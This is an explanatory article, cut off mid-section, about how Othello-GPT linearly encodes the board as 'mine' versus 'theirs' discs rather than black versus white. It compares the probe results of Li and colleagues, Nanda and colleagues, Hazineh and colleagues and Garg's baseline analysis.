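# The linear "mine versus theirs" encoding of the board in Othello-GPT

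## Othello, the model trained on its moves, and linear probes

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts the next move in a written record of the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built it in *Emergent World Representations* to study whether a network that learns only to continue sequences, as a language model does, memorises surface regularities or forms an internal representation of the process that produces the sequences. In Othello, that process has an obvious state, the board position, which a short program can compute for every move. The network never receives the position, but Li and colleagues found it represented inside the network, in a form that looked complicated.

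Neel Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, then showed that a much simpler method, a linear probe, recovers the board if each disc is labeled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested this systematically in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Their result bears on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions in their activation space.

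### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 tiles. The columns are a to h from left to right, and the rows are 1 to 8 from top to bottom. The game starts with four discs on the centre tiles, black on d5 and e4 and white on d4 and e5. The rules below follow the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* and the textbook chapter *Rules and notation*.

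- Black moves first.
- A move places a disc on an empty tile so that, along at least one horizontal, vertical or diagonal line, an unbroken run of opposing discs lies between the new disc and another disc of the same colour.
- Every disc in such a run flips to the mover's colour, in all directions at once. A move that flips nothing is illegal.
- A player with no legal move passes. A player who has one must move.
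- The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

The first two moves of a game might go as follows. B is a black disc, W is a white disc, and a dot is an empty tile. Tiles not shown are empty.

```
     start          Black f5        White f6

    c d e f         c d e f         c d e f
3   . . . .     3   . . . .     3   . . . .
4   . W B .     4   . W B .     4   . W B .
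5   . B W .     5   . B B B     5   . B W B
6   . . . .     6   . . . .     6   . . . W
```

When Black plays f5, the discs on f5 and d5 enclose the white disc on e5, which turns black. White's reply on f6 encloses the same disc along the diagonal from d4 and turns it white again. The written record of these two moves is just "f5, f6". It gives the tile where each disc was placed but not the flips. Discs never leave their tiles, so the moves in the record show which tiles are occupied. The colours are harder to work out because they depend on the order of the moves, and one move can flip discs several tiles away in several directions. Nanda thinks this makes the state of an Othello board much harder to compute than that of a chess board.

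### The model and its training

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the kind of network that underlies current language models, with 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and an internal width of 512 numbers. It has 25.3 million parameters, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026). Li and colleagues gave it a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each tile on which a player can place a disc (the four centre tiles are full from the start). Nanda counts 61 because he includes a special token that he describes as a pass. The token for f5 is the same whether Black or White plays there. Each token starts out as a random vector, so the input doesn't indicate that f5 is next to f6.

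Li and colleagues trained one version on four-fifths of about 140,000 championship games, keeping the rest for validation, and another on 20 million synthetic games made up of legal moves. Here, Othello-GPT means the version trained on synthetic games. Li and colleagues write that they sampled these games uniformly from the end points of the tree of possible games, whereas Nanda describes a generator that picks each move uniformly from the legal ones. These are not quite the same distribution, but in both cases the games contain no strategy, so nothing in them trains a network to prefer good moves to bad ones.

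Othello-GPT is trained the way a language model is. It receives the first 59 moves of a 60-move game and, after each one, outputs a probability for every token as the next move. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the move that was actually played. After Black's first move the target is White's reply, after that reply it is Black's second move, and so on, so the same weights predict moves for both players in alternation.

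The next move in the data is close to a random draw from the legal moves, so the best possible prediction spreads its probability over all of them. Othello-GPT comes near this. In the games Nanda inspected, it assigned legal moves log probabilities of about −2 (roughly 13% each) and illegal moves about −11 (roughly 0.002% each).

Li and colleagues measured how often the network's most probable move was illegal. On games outside the training set the rate was 0.01%, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training and 5.17% for the championship version. They then trained another copy on 20 million games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and so a quarter of the game tree. (They list the openings as C5, D6, E3 and F4, which fit a mirror image of the starting position drawn above; the game is otherwise the same.) That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%. This rules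 out memorized move sequences as the explanation, but not memorized positions, since a game from the missing quarter can reach a position that also occurs elsewhere in the tree.

A programmer would solve the task by keeping a board in memory and updating it after every move. A transformer cannot do that, because it processes all positions in the sequence in parallel through a fixed number of layers. As Nanda and colleagues point out, updating the board move by move would take 60 layers, one for each move in the longest game, and Othello-GPT has 8. So it was not obvious in advance whether the network would compute the board at all, or in what form.

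### The residual stream

The place to look for the board is the residual stream. At every position in the sequence the network holds a vector of 512 numbers. It begins as the embedding of the move at that position, and each layer then adds something to it. Write $x_t^{l}$ for the vector at position $t$ on entry to layer $l$. The layer performs two additions:

$$x_t^{\text{mid}} = x_t^{l} + \sum_{h=1}^{8} \text{Att}_h^{l}, \qquad x_t^{l+1} = x_t^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_t^{\text{mid}})$$

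The terms $\text{Att}_h^{l}$ are the outputs of the eight attention heads, which carry information to position $t$ only from that position and earlier ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at position $t$ into scores for the tokens, which give the prediction for the next move.

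Anything the network has worked out about the game by move $t$ must therefore pass through this one vector for later layers to use it at that position. The vector is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. If a weighted sum of its entries reveals a fact about the board, a researcher can split that weighted sum into one contribution per head and per layer and trace which heads and layers supplied the fact. This is a large part of why interpretability researchers care whether a representation is linear.

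### Linear and nonlinear probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations while the network stays frozen. For Othello-GPT, the property is the state of a tile, and a program that replays the game provides the correct answers. Li and colleagues used absolute labels, which mark each tile as black, white or empty.

A linear probe for one tile consists of a matrix $W$ of 512 by 3 weights, one column for each label. Call the columns $w_{\text{black}}$, $w_{\text{white}}$ and $w_{\text{empty}}$. The probe multiplies each column entry by entry with the activation vector $x$, adds up the products to get three scores, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

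$$p(\text{black} \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,w_{\text{black}} \cdot x}}{e^{\,w_{\text{black}} \cdot x} + e^{\,w_{\text{white}} \cdot x} + e^{\,w_{\text{empty}} \cdot x}}$$

and likewise for the other two labels. The label with the highest score wins. Each column is a direction in the 512-dimensional space, and its score rises as the activation moves along that direction. The verdict between black and white depends only on the sign of $(w_{\text{black}} - w_{\text{white}}) \cdot x$, so the probe in effect cuts the space in two with a flat boundary. Covering the board takes 64 such matrices, 98,304 weights in all.

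A nonlinear probe puts a hidden layer in between:

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}\big(W_1^{\top}\, \text{ReLU}(W_2^{\top} x)\big)$$

Here $W_2$ computes several weighted sums, the ReLU function replaces the negative ones with zero, and $W_1$ combines the results into the three scores. Replacing the negative sums with zero lets the probe respond to combinations of features that no single weighted sum can express, and lets its decision boundaries bend.

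That extra power makes a good score harder to interpret. If the activations held only a compressed list of the moves, a strong enough probe could decode the moves, work out the flips and output the right colours, even though the network had never computed a board. In Nanda's extreme example, the probe is a second large network that computes the board from scratch. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raises the same objection in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, and it left her unimpressed by the first Othello-GPT results. The objection applies much less to a linear probe, because a weighted sum cannot simulate a game.

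### What Li and colleagues found in 2022

Li and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on the activations after each of the eight layers. The table gives the lowest error rate across all layers for classifying the state of a tile.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship version | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Othello-GPT (synthetic) | 20.4% | 1.7% |

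For comparison, a probe that always answers "empty" is wrong on about 47% of tiles. Probes on an untrained network do better than that, because even its activations preserve some trace of which moves occurred. The linear probe on the trained network improves on the untrained result by only about six points. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a linear classifier that received only a record of where the discs had landed, without any flips, labelled 76.8% of tiles correctly. A linear probe on Othello-GPT's activations managed 74.5% with the same black, white and empty labels. (This is lower than the accuracy of almost 80% implied by Li and colleagues' error rate, but the two teams drew their own samples and trained their own probes.) This comparison suggests that the linear probe picks up which tiles are occupied but does little better than guess at who holds them.

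The nonlinear probe recovered the board almost perfectly from the trained network but barely beat the linear probe on the untrained one (first row of the table). This is some evidence that the probe wasn't computing the board entirely by itself from a trace of the move list, since such a probe would probably do well on both networks. However, training might have made the moves easier to decode without producing a representation of the board. Accuracy also rose as Li and colleagues gave the probe more hidden units, which fits a probe that does some of the computation itself.

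They therefore edited the activations. In *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, published in The Gradient, Kenneth Li explains the idea with a crow that listens to games through a window and calls out legal moves. Someone finds seeds on the windowsill, laid out like the current position. If someone rearranges the seeds and the crow's next call is legal only in the new arrangement, the crow must be using the seeds to choose its moves.

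The equivalent for the network is to change the activations until the probe decodes a different board, then run the remaining layers and see which moves the network predicts. The second position in the diagram above illustrates this. After Black's f5, White can legally play d6, f4 or f6. If only the disc on e5 is turned back to white, the legal moves become c5, d6, e3, f4 and g5. A network that relies on its internal board should switch its predictions from the first set to the second.

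To make the change, Li and colleagues used gradient descent on the activation vector itself, with the probe's weights fixed:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

where $B'$ is the desired board, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's output is from it, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. A single edit at a middle layer was not enough, because later layers still draw on information from before the edit and partly restore the old board. The best results came from repeating the edit at the last position in the sequence at every layer from the fourth to the eighth.

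The test had 2,000 cases. In half of them legal play could reach the altered board, and in the other half it could not. The example with e5 belongs to the second kind, since Black's first move always flips a disc. For each case, Li and colleagues took the network's top N predictions, where N was the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The average was 0.12 errors per case on reachable boards and 0.06 on unreachable ones. The null intervention, which leaves the activations unchanged but scores the predictions against the altered board, averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors respectively.

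The unreachable boards provide the stronger evidence because no sequence of moves leads to them, so a network that relied only on a stored list of moves would have no way to derive the new legal moves. Nanda distrusted the method at first because gradient descent can easily push activations far from anything the network normally produces, but he judged the outcome very strong evidence that the probe had found something the network uses.

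The two experiments indicated that the network contained a board and used it, yet no linear probe could find the colours. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way". Nanda saw another possibility, that the network might store simpler features along linear directions, from which the nonlinear probe computed black and white. Edits through the probe would then succeed because they shifted those simpler features too. He favoured this explanation beforehand, but he counted the success of the edits as moderate evidence against it.

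## Why a linear probe fails on black and white but works on mine and theirs

Nanda came to the simpler features through a single neuron. He cut one game off after 30 moves and replaced the last move with a different one, which turned the tile he calls C0 from legal to illegal. He then ran the network on the altered game while copying in activations from the original, one neuron at a time, to find out which of them restored the network's score for C0. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 restored 75% of it on its own. (Nanda numbers layers and board columns from 0.)

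Nanda then looked at the 30 positions, out of about 3,000, in which this neuron was most active. When Black was to move, D1 held a white disc and E2 a black one. When White was to move, the colours were reversed. Describing this pattern in black and white takes a separate rule for each player's turn, but one rule covers both if the discs are described relative to the player to move. D1 holds an opposing disc and E2 one of the mover's own, so a disc on C0, the next tile along that diagonal, captures D1. The neuron was inactive in many other positions with this pattern, but the result made Nanda suspect that linear probes were failing because the game is turn-based. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah pointed out to him that "mine" and "theirs" were clearer names for the two kinds of disc.

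### The relabelling

At position $t$, the network has received $t$ moves and must predict the next one. A tile is "mine" if it holds a disc of the player to move, meaning the player who makes that next move, "theirs" if it holds a disc of the opponent, and "empty" otherwise. The player to move normally changes at every position, so the side from which the labels describe the board normally changes too.

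For a tile that holds a disc, write

- $s = +1$ if the disc is black and $s = -1$ if it is white,
- $p = +1$ if Black is to move and $p = -1$ if White is to move,
- $m = +1$ if the tile is mine and $m = -1$ if it is theirs.

Then

$$m = s \cdot p \qquad \text{and, because } p^2 = 1, \qquad s = m \cdot p.$$

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between the black/white and mine/theirs labels with a single multiplication, so neither labelling contains more information about the board. Empty tiles have the same label in both.

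Papers use different names for these labels. Nanda and colleagues write "yours" for "theirs", *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses "current" and "opponent", and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) calls black/white the "old" representation and mine/yours the "new" one.

The numbering of positions is a worse source of confusion. With $t$ as defined above, Black is to move when $t$ is even, since Black moves first. Nanda and colleagues and the *Tensor Product* paper call these positions odd, which follows from numbering each position by the next move. The phrase "Black to move" avoids the ambiguity.

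Mine-versus-theirs labels also handle passes, which break the alternation between Black and White. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained his own copy of the model on 5 million random games and warns that flipping the labels at every second position is not enough. If White has no legal move, Black plays twice in a row, and strict alternation would mislabel every disc from then on. Baldwin therefore worked out the player to move for each position, whereas Nanda threw out all games with passes.

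The network must also handle passes, which the move record does not mark. According to *How High Is 0.6?*, Othello-GPT's top prediction is legal in 99.94% of all positions and in 98.67% of those after a pass. That would be hard to achieve by counting moves alone, so the network probably has some other way of determining whose turn it is.

### One tile over four moves

The game from the previous section can continue with Black d3, which flips the white disc on d4, and White e3, which flips the black disc on e4.

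```
     White f6        Black d3        White e3

    c d e f         c d e f         c d e f
3   . . . .     3   . B . .     3   . B W .
4   . W B .     4   . B B .     4   . B W .
5   . B W B     5   . B W B     5   . B W B
6   . . . W     6   . . . W     6   . . . W
```

The table follows d4 through the first four moves. The last column gives the predicted sign of the activation along d4's tile direction, which separates mine from theirs, if the network stores relative labels linearly. These signs are not measurements from this game.

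| $t$ | Last move | Player to move | Disc on d4 | Relative label | Sign along the tile direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black f5 | White | white | mine | + |
| 2 | White f6 | Black | white | theirs | − |
| 3 | Black d3 | White | black | theirs | − |
| 4 | White e3 | Black | black | mine | + |

The disc on d4 stays white between the first and second positions, but its label changes from mine to theirs because the turn passes to Black. Between the second and third, Black captures the disc, and its label stays theirs because its colour and the turn both change.

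Along the mine-versus-theirs direction, a disc of either colour has a positive sign on one player's turn and a negative sign on the other's. Whichever sign a linear probe assigns to black, using this direction to classify discs by colour gives the right answer in only two of the four combinations of disc colour and player to move, which is no better than guessing.

### Colour as an exclusive-or

The argument becomes exact with one assumption, that the activation vector holds $m$ and $p$ along separate directions:

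$$x = m\,u + p\,v + r$$

Here $u$ is the tile direction, $v$ is a direction that carries the turn, and $r$ is everything else. A linear probe can then read both $m$ and $p$. It cannot read their product, and the product is the colour. The four possible combinations look like this, with B and W for the colour of the disc:

```
 p = +1 (Black to move)        W            B

 p = -1 (White to move)        B            W

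                            m = -1        m = +1
                           (theirs)       (mine)
```

A disc is black when $m$ and $p$ agree and white when they differ. This is the exclusive-or pattern, a standard example of a problem that no linear classifier can solve. The four positions of d4 in the table each fall on a different corner.

To separate the colours, a linear probe needs weights $a$ and $b$ and a constant $c$ (any part of the activations that never varies can serve as the constant) such that $a m + b p + c$ is positive for black and negative for white. The two black corners require

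$$a + b + c > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -a - b + c > 0,$$

which add up to $2c > 0$. The two white corners require

$$a - b + c < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -a + b + c < 0,$$

which add up to $2c < 0$. No $c$ satisfies both, so a straight line gets at most three corners right. The line $m + p - 1 = 0$ does get three: it puts the top right corner on the black side and the other three on the white side, and is wrong only about the black disc at the bottom left.

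A linear probe that classified three of the four corners correctly would still get the colour right for three discs in four, if the corners are equally common. Actual linear probes do much worse and, as the previous section explained, seem to do little better than guessing.

The reason lies in how researchers train probes. Training does not count correct answers. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a confident wrong answer heavily, and the line that gets three corners right is most confident about the corner it gets wrong. If a probe starts with zero weights, the first training step changes the weight $a$ on the tile direction in proportion to the average of $s \cdot m$ over the training positions. That average is

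$$\text{mean}(s \cdot m) = \text{mean}(s^2 \cdot p) = \text{mean}(p) \approx 0,$$

because Black and White are to move about equally often. Positions with Black to move push the weight one way, positions with White to move push it back by the same amount, and the signal for the colour cancels. If the four corners are equally common, the same happens to $b$ and $c$. The loss has no other minimum to move towards, so the best linear probe assigns 50% to each colour, for every disc.

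In real games the corners are not quite equally common. Each move adds a disc and flips at least one more to the mover's colour, so the player who has just moved tends to own somewhat more than half of the discs. The average of $s \cdot p$, which equals the average of $m$, is therefore slightly negative, and a linear probe can gain a little by guessing that any disc belongs to the player who moved last. It can also use any information in the activations about who placed each disc, but neither helps much.

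If the network also stored absolute colour along a third direction, a linear probe would find that direction whatever else the activations contained. The failure of linear probes on black and white therefore suggests that Othello-GPT does not keep a linear record of absolute colour alongside the relative one.

### How a hidden layer recovers the colour

A nonlinear probe doesn't have this problem, and it needs very little extra machinery to avoid it. The sum $m + p$ equals 2 or −2 when $m$ and $p$ agree and 0 when they differ, so

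$$s = |m + p| - 1.$$

A pair of ReLU units can compute an absolute value:

$$|m + p| = \text{ReLU}(m + p) + \text{ReLU}(-m - p)$$

So two hidden units and a constant are enough to tell black from white on one tile. A probe with no constant term, as in the formula in the previous section, can do it with four hidden units by scoring black as $|m + p|$ and white as $|m - p|$.

Nanda conjectured that the nonlinear probe of Li and colleagues took the exclusive-or of two features, "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour". The algebra shows that such a probe could have worked with few units, and it may also explain two of the 2022 results.

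The original probe's accuracy rose as its hidden layer grew. Baldwin describes this probe as a single hidden layer that predicts the whole board. At two units per tile, the 64 tiles need 128 units, so a narrower layer would have fewer than two per tile.

The linear account would also explain why edits that changed one disc through the probe succeeded. If the probe computes $m \cdot p$, reversing either that tile's $m$ or $p$ would change the disc's decoded colour. Reversing $p$ would also change the decoded colour of every other disc, but the target board keeps those the same. Gradient descent would therefore have had to alter $m$ for that one tile, which is the mine-or-theirs feature that the linear account says the network uses.

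Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the conjecture. One test would be to check whether the hidden units of a trained nonlinear probe receive $m + p$ and $m - p$ as input. Another would be to remove the turn direction from the activations and see whether the nonlinear probe can then only guess colours, as it should if it relies on $p$.

Baldwin trained a linear probe to predict the next player from the activations of his retrained model, and it was right more than 99% of the time. This confirms one of the two ingredients, that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the turn. He also reports that the directions for "black to play" and "white to play" are nearly negatives of each other, but this is weak evidence about the network, because training any two-way softmax probe pushes its two columns by equal and opposite amounts.

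His edits are more informative. In a position with White to move, he added a large multiple of the "black to play" direction after layer 1. The model then gave high probability to the moves that were legal for Black, along with two illegal moves. Over the following layers, the board that his mine/theirs probe decoded gradually shifted towards one with mine and theirs swapped, though it never became an exact inversion. This suggests that the network itself uses the turn to work out whose disc is whose, but it doesn't show what the nonlinear probe does.

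*How High Is 0.6?* also provides indirect support. It trained nonlinear probes on Othello-GPT with both kinds of label, using only about 4,700 positions per tile. The probes reached 89.2% on black, white and empty and 98.5% on mine, theirs and empty. The activations and the type of probe were the same, so the gap must come from the labels. The conjecture predicts this gap, since a probe with absolute labels has to learn the product from its examples and a probe with relative labels does not. But any other explanation in which black and white are the harder target would also predict a gap.

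### Separate probes for Black's turn and White's turn

If the exclusive-or account is right, the colour is linear once the turn is held fixed. With Black to move, $p = 1$ and $s = m$. With White to move, $p = -1$ and $s = -m$, so the colour is still linear but has the opposite sign. In the experiment that convinced him, Nanda kept the labels black, white and empty and trained one linear probe on the Black-to-move positions and another on the White-to-move positions.

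He used the residual stream after layer 6 and a training set of four million synthetic games, though he says far fewer would have been enough. He left out the first and last five moves of each game because the network behaves oddly there. For example, the activation vector on the first move is about 20 times as long as on any other. For each tile, he subtracted each probe's white direction from its black direction and compared the results.

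The three possible outcomes have different implications:

- If the network stores absolute colour, the two probes should find the same direction, because a black disc is a black disc whoever moves next.
- If it has unrelated codes for the two players' turns, the two directions should have no particular relation.
- If it stores mine and theirs, the direction for Black's turn should be $u$ and the direction for White's turn should be $-u$.

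Nanda found that the probe trained on Black's turns and the probe trained on White's turns were nearly negations of each other. Each was almost perfect on its own player's turns, and the Black-turn probe also worked fairly well on White's turns, without further training, once he swapped its black and white outputs. With this swap on White's turns, the probe classifies pieces as mine or theirs instead of black or white.

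The result also explains why a single probe for all positions fails. It would have to point along $u$ for half of its training data and along $-u$ for the other half, and these directions average to zero. Nanda calls this "a pathological example for linear probes".

The transfer was worse on the corner tiles. Nanda gives no reason, but corners are empty for most of a typical game, so the probes had few discs there to learn from. The test was also easier than that of Li and colleagues because it left out the opening and closing moves, which as far as Nanda knew they had included, and it covered only 100 games, or 5,000 positions. These limits affect the probes' accuracy more than the sign, which is what separates the three outcomes. Noise or a shortage of data would make the two directions less alike, but not opposite.

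In hindsight, Nanda thought it would have been cleaner to train one probe on all positions, with the labels flipped according to whose turn it was. Nanda and colleagues did this, training a separate probe for each layer, and the best one reached 99.6% accuracy.

### Whether the labels do the probe's work

The relabelling might look like a trick because part of the computation seems to have moved from the probe into the labels. The researcher works out whose turn it is, multiplies every colour by the answer, and then describes the problem as linear.

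The mine-versus-theirs labels differ from the black-and-white labels by only one bit per position, whose turn it is, and that bit is the same for all 64 tiles. The hard part of computing the board is tracking which discs have been flipped, and both labellings require it. For example, a mine-versus-theirs probe still has to classify a disc correctly after it has been flipped five times.

*How High Is 0.6?* provides a check on whether the relabelling itself makes linear probes succeed. A classifier given only a record of where the discs had landed got 80.8% of tiles right under the relative labels, four points more than under the absolute ones, so relabelling alone helps a little. Adding Othello-GPT's activations to that record raised accuracy by 18 points under the relative labels but did not raise it under the absolute ones. If the relabelling were responsible, the record of placements should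 have benefited from it about as much as the activations did.

The 2022 measurement was correct. Black and white are nonlinear in Othello-GPT's activations, and Nanda and colleagues say that their results do not contradict those of Li and colleagues. They dispute the step from "no linear probe finds the colours" to "the board is not linearly represented", which holds only if the network represents the board in terms of black and white. They treat the episode as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions", because a person looking at an Othello board sees two colours and so would naturally probe for them.

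## How accurately each layer's activations give the board

Nanda and colleagues measured how much of the board a linear probe with relative labels recovers at each layer of Othello-GPT. They trained one probe per layer on 3.5 million games, checked it at intervals on 512 validation games, and stopped after ten checks in a row without improvement. The probes converged after around 100,000 training samples, far fewer than were available. The score for each layer is the share of tiles that its probe labels correctly in 1,000 further games.

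They compared these scores with four others. The first two came from a linear and a nonlinear probe with absolute labels, as in the 2022 study. The third came from a linear probe trained on a network with random weights. The fourth came from a rule that ignores the game in progress and gives each tile its most common label at that move number in 60,000 training games.

### Which column is which layer

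The results are in eight columns, from $x^0$ to $x^7$, where $x^0$ denotes the embedding of the latest move, before any layer has added to it. The accuracies for absolute labels are consistent with this. At $x^0$ the linear probe scores 62.2% and the nonlinear probe 63.4%, barely more than the 61.8% of the rule that ignores the game.

The row for relative labels starts at 90.9%, which cannot come from the embedding, because the embedding has no information about moves before the latest one. Nanda and colleagues also used a probe on the embedding to classify tiles as only empty or not empty, and it was right 76.8% of the time. A probe that correctly labels a tile as mine, theirs or empty also gets this easier question right, so 90.9% on the harder task seems unlikely from the embedding. The row for relative labels probably starts after the first layer, although the column heading is the same.

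Other teams' results support reading $x^0$ in the relative row as "after layer 1". Dean Hazineh, Zechen Zhang and Jeffrey Chiu, in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained an 8-layer network on over 20 million random games and numbered its layers from 1 to 8. With this reading, their results and the relative row differ by at most 0.1 points at any layer. If $x^0$ instead means the embedding, they differ by four points at layer 1 (94.8% against 90.8%). The nonlinear row with absolute labels needs no such shift, because as printed it is within about a point of what Li and colleagues found after layers 1 to 7.

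The table compares the results on this basis. Each entry is the percentage of tiles classified correctly, which for Li and colleagues is 100 minus their error rate.

| After layer | Relative, linear (Nanda and colleagues) | Relative, linear (Hazineh and colleagues) | Absolute, nonlinear (Nanda and colleagues) | Absolute, nonlinear (Li and colleagues) | Absolute, linear (Nanda and colleagues) | Absolute, linear (Hazineh and colleagues) | Absolute, linear (Li and colleagues) |
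|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | – | – | 63.4 | – | 62.2 | – | – |
| 1 | 90.9 | 90.8 | 88.6 | 88.7 | 74.8 | 75.7 | 78.1 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 92.5 | 74.9 | 75.8 | 79.5 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 96.3 | 95.2 | 75.0 | 75.7 | 79.6 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 96.6 | 75.0 | 75.7 | 79.4 |
| 5 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 98.3 | 97.6 | 74.9 | 75.6 | 78.9 |
| 6 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 98.7 | 98.2 | 74.8 | 75.4 | 78.4 |
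| 7 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 74.4 | 74.9 | 77.8 |
| 8 | 99.5 | 99.5 | – | 95.4 | – | 74.9 | 76.9 |

The linear probe with relative labels gets about six of the board's 64 tiles wrong after the first layer and about one after the fourth. After the seventh layer, it gets one tile wrong in every four boards. On 1,000 held-out games, newer probes in *From States to Dynamics* were 99.40%, 99.48% and 99.43% accurate after the last three layers, close to both earlier results.

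The linear probe with relative labels also beats the nonlinear probe with absolute labels at every layer where Nanda and colleagues tested both, although a linear probe is a weaker classifier. Its lead is 2.3 percentage points after layer 1 and 0.7 points after layers 5 and 6. The printed columns make the lead look larger than it is, since at $x^1$ they show 94.8% beside 88.6%, a gap of 6.2 points.

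The largest disagreement in the table is over linear probes with absolute labels, where Li and colleagues' scores are two to five points higher than the other two teams'. The cause is unclear. Li and colleagues randomly assigned individual positions, not whole games, to training and validation, so positions from one game could land in both sets, but a linear probe has so few weights that this could hardly raise its score.

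### Smaller networks

Hazineh and colleagues also trained networks with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads per layer. They tested the networks on 500 games, or 29,500 predictions. The smallest network, with one layer and one head, predicted a legal move 94.9% of the time, and the best of the five they compared did so 99.9% of the time.

They then trained linear probes with relative labels on every layer of these networks. Accuracy depended on the layer's depth and hardly at all on how many layers came after it. The first-layer probe was about equally accurate in networks of one, four and eight layers. It scored 90.8% in the eight-layer network, so even a one-layer network must linearly encode roughly nine tenths of the board.

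Probe accuracy alone cannot show whether a network uses the board the probe decodes. When Hazineh and colleagues edited the activations along the probe's directions (described in the next section), the one-layer network's predictions did not follow the edited board as the deeper networks' did.

### What the baselines are worth

The 90.9% accuracy after one layer looks most impressive beside the random network of Nanda and colleagues, where the linear probe scored between 33.9% and 37%. This baseline is suspiciously low. After $t$ moves, $60 - t$ tiles are empty, which averages 30 of the 64 tiles over the first 59 moves, so a probe that answered "empty" for every tile would be right about 47% of the time. A properly fitted probe should do at least that well, and random guessing among three labels would score about one third. There was probably an error in fitting or scoring this probe.

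Li and colleagues got 71.1% to 73.3% from linear probes on their random network, which is a more believable baseline, though for absolute labels. (They print two error rates for the constant answer "empty", 52.95% in the main text and 47% in a footnote. The count above supports 52.95%, so the 47% quoted earlier as its error rate is really its accuracy.)

The rule based on the most common label, at 61.8%, has a different weakness. It shows how accurate a guess from the move number alone can be, but the network sees the whole list of moves, from which much of the board can be worked out without computing any flips. Testing whether the activations hold the result of computing the flips requires a baseline that includes everything that is easy to get from the list.

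### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Pranjal Garg built such a baseline in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which re-examines several published probing results. The method places every probe score between two reference points:

- The floor is the accuracy that a classifier reaches from a simple description of the input, without access to the network's activations.
- The ceiling is the accuracy that anyone could reach from the complete input. In Othello it is exactly 100%, since the moves determine the board.

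The headroom is the distance between them. A probe's normalised score is the share of the headroom that it recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A score of 1 means the probe recovers everything the input determines, and 0 means it does no better than the simple description. The score can be negative because a probe can fail to extract even the information in the simple description.

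For Othello, Garg defined three descriptions, each of which includes the one before it. None of them simulates a flip.

- The timing description gives the move number and the position of the tile.
- The recent-moves description adds whether the tile was among the last four moves, which player moved there, and how far the tile lies from the latest move.
- The placement description adds whether anyone has ever played on the tile, which of the two players did so, and how many moves ago.

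The placement description is the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. In the four-move game from the previous section, it would give the correct colour for six of the eight discs, missing d4 and e4, which have each flipped once. It would be right about e5 only because that disc flipped twice, back to white.

Garg picked eight positions from each of 1,000 random games and used every tile at each position, which makes 512,000 examples. The games were split 60/20/20 for fitting classifiers, choosing among them and final testing. Garg used the same kinds of classifier, linear and nonlinear, to predict the board from the descriptions and from Othello-GPT's activations. The table gives the percentage of tiles they got right. Always giving the same answer gets at most 46%.

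| What the classifier receives | Absolute labels, nonlinear | Absolute labels, linear | Relative labels, nonlinear | Relative labels, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 62 | 56 | 62 | 56 |
| Recent moves | 66 | 60 | 66 | 57 |
| Placement | 80 | 76 | 81 | 80 |
| Othello-GPT's activations | 89.2 | 74.5 | 98.5 | 98.6 |

The timing floor of 62% agrees with the 61.8% accuracy of the rule that Nanda and colleagues used, which had the same information. Adding the last four moves raises the floor by only four points, which is further evidence that the embedding, which has only one move, could not have given 90.9%.

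Placement is the demanding comparison. The linear probe with relative labels reaches 98.6%, against a floor of 81%, and recovers 92% of the headroom. Nearly all of the 19 points that separate the placement record from the true board come from flips, so the activations must contain the result of flipping discs, in a form that a weighted sum can read. For absolute labels, the linear probe reaches 74.5% against a floor of 80%:

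$$U \approx \frac{0.745 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} \approx -0.3$$

A raw accuracy of 74.5% therefore counts as less than nothing on this scale.

The floor depends on what the descriptions leave out, and Garg notes that adding a rough rule for guessing flips would raise it. This would change little for the relative labels. Even if such a rule got 90% of tiles right, a probe with 98.6% accuracy would still close 86% of the gap between that floor and perfect accuracy.

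If the 81% placement floor also applies to the games of Nanda and colleagues, then after layer 1 their probe closes about half of the gap between that floor and perfect accuracy. It closes nearly three quarters after layer 2 and about nine tenths after layer 4. These shares are rough because the floor and the probe accuracies come from different samples of games, but they suggest that a single layer already works out the effect of many flips and that the later layers mostly correct the remaining errors.

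The nonlinear probe with absolute labels recovers only 45% of the headroom above the placement floor, but this figure reflects the small sample mentioned earlier more than it reflects the network. Garg trained the probes on that sample and calls their accuracies lower bounds. With far more data, the nonlinear probe of Nanda and colleagues reached 98.7%, which would be more than 90% of the same headroom. Linear probes with relative labels lose only one point on the small sample (98.6% against 99.6%).

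### Why 75% is not three quarters of the board

Splitting the tiles into empty and occupied ones shows that the linear probe with absolute labels did not find an approximate version of the board, despite its 75% accuracy.

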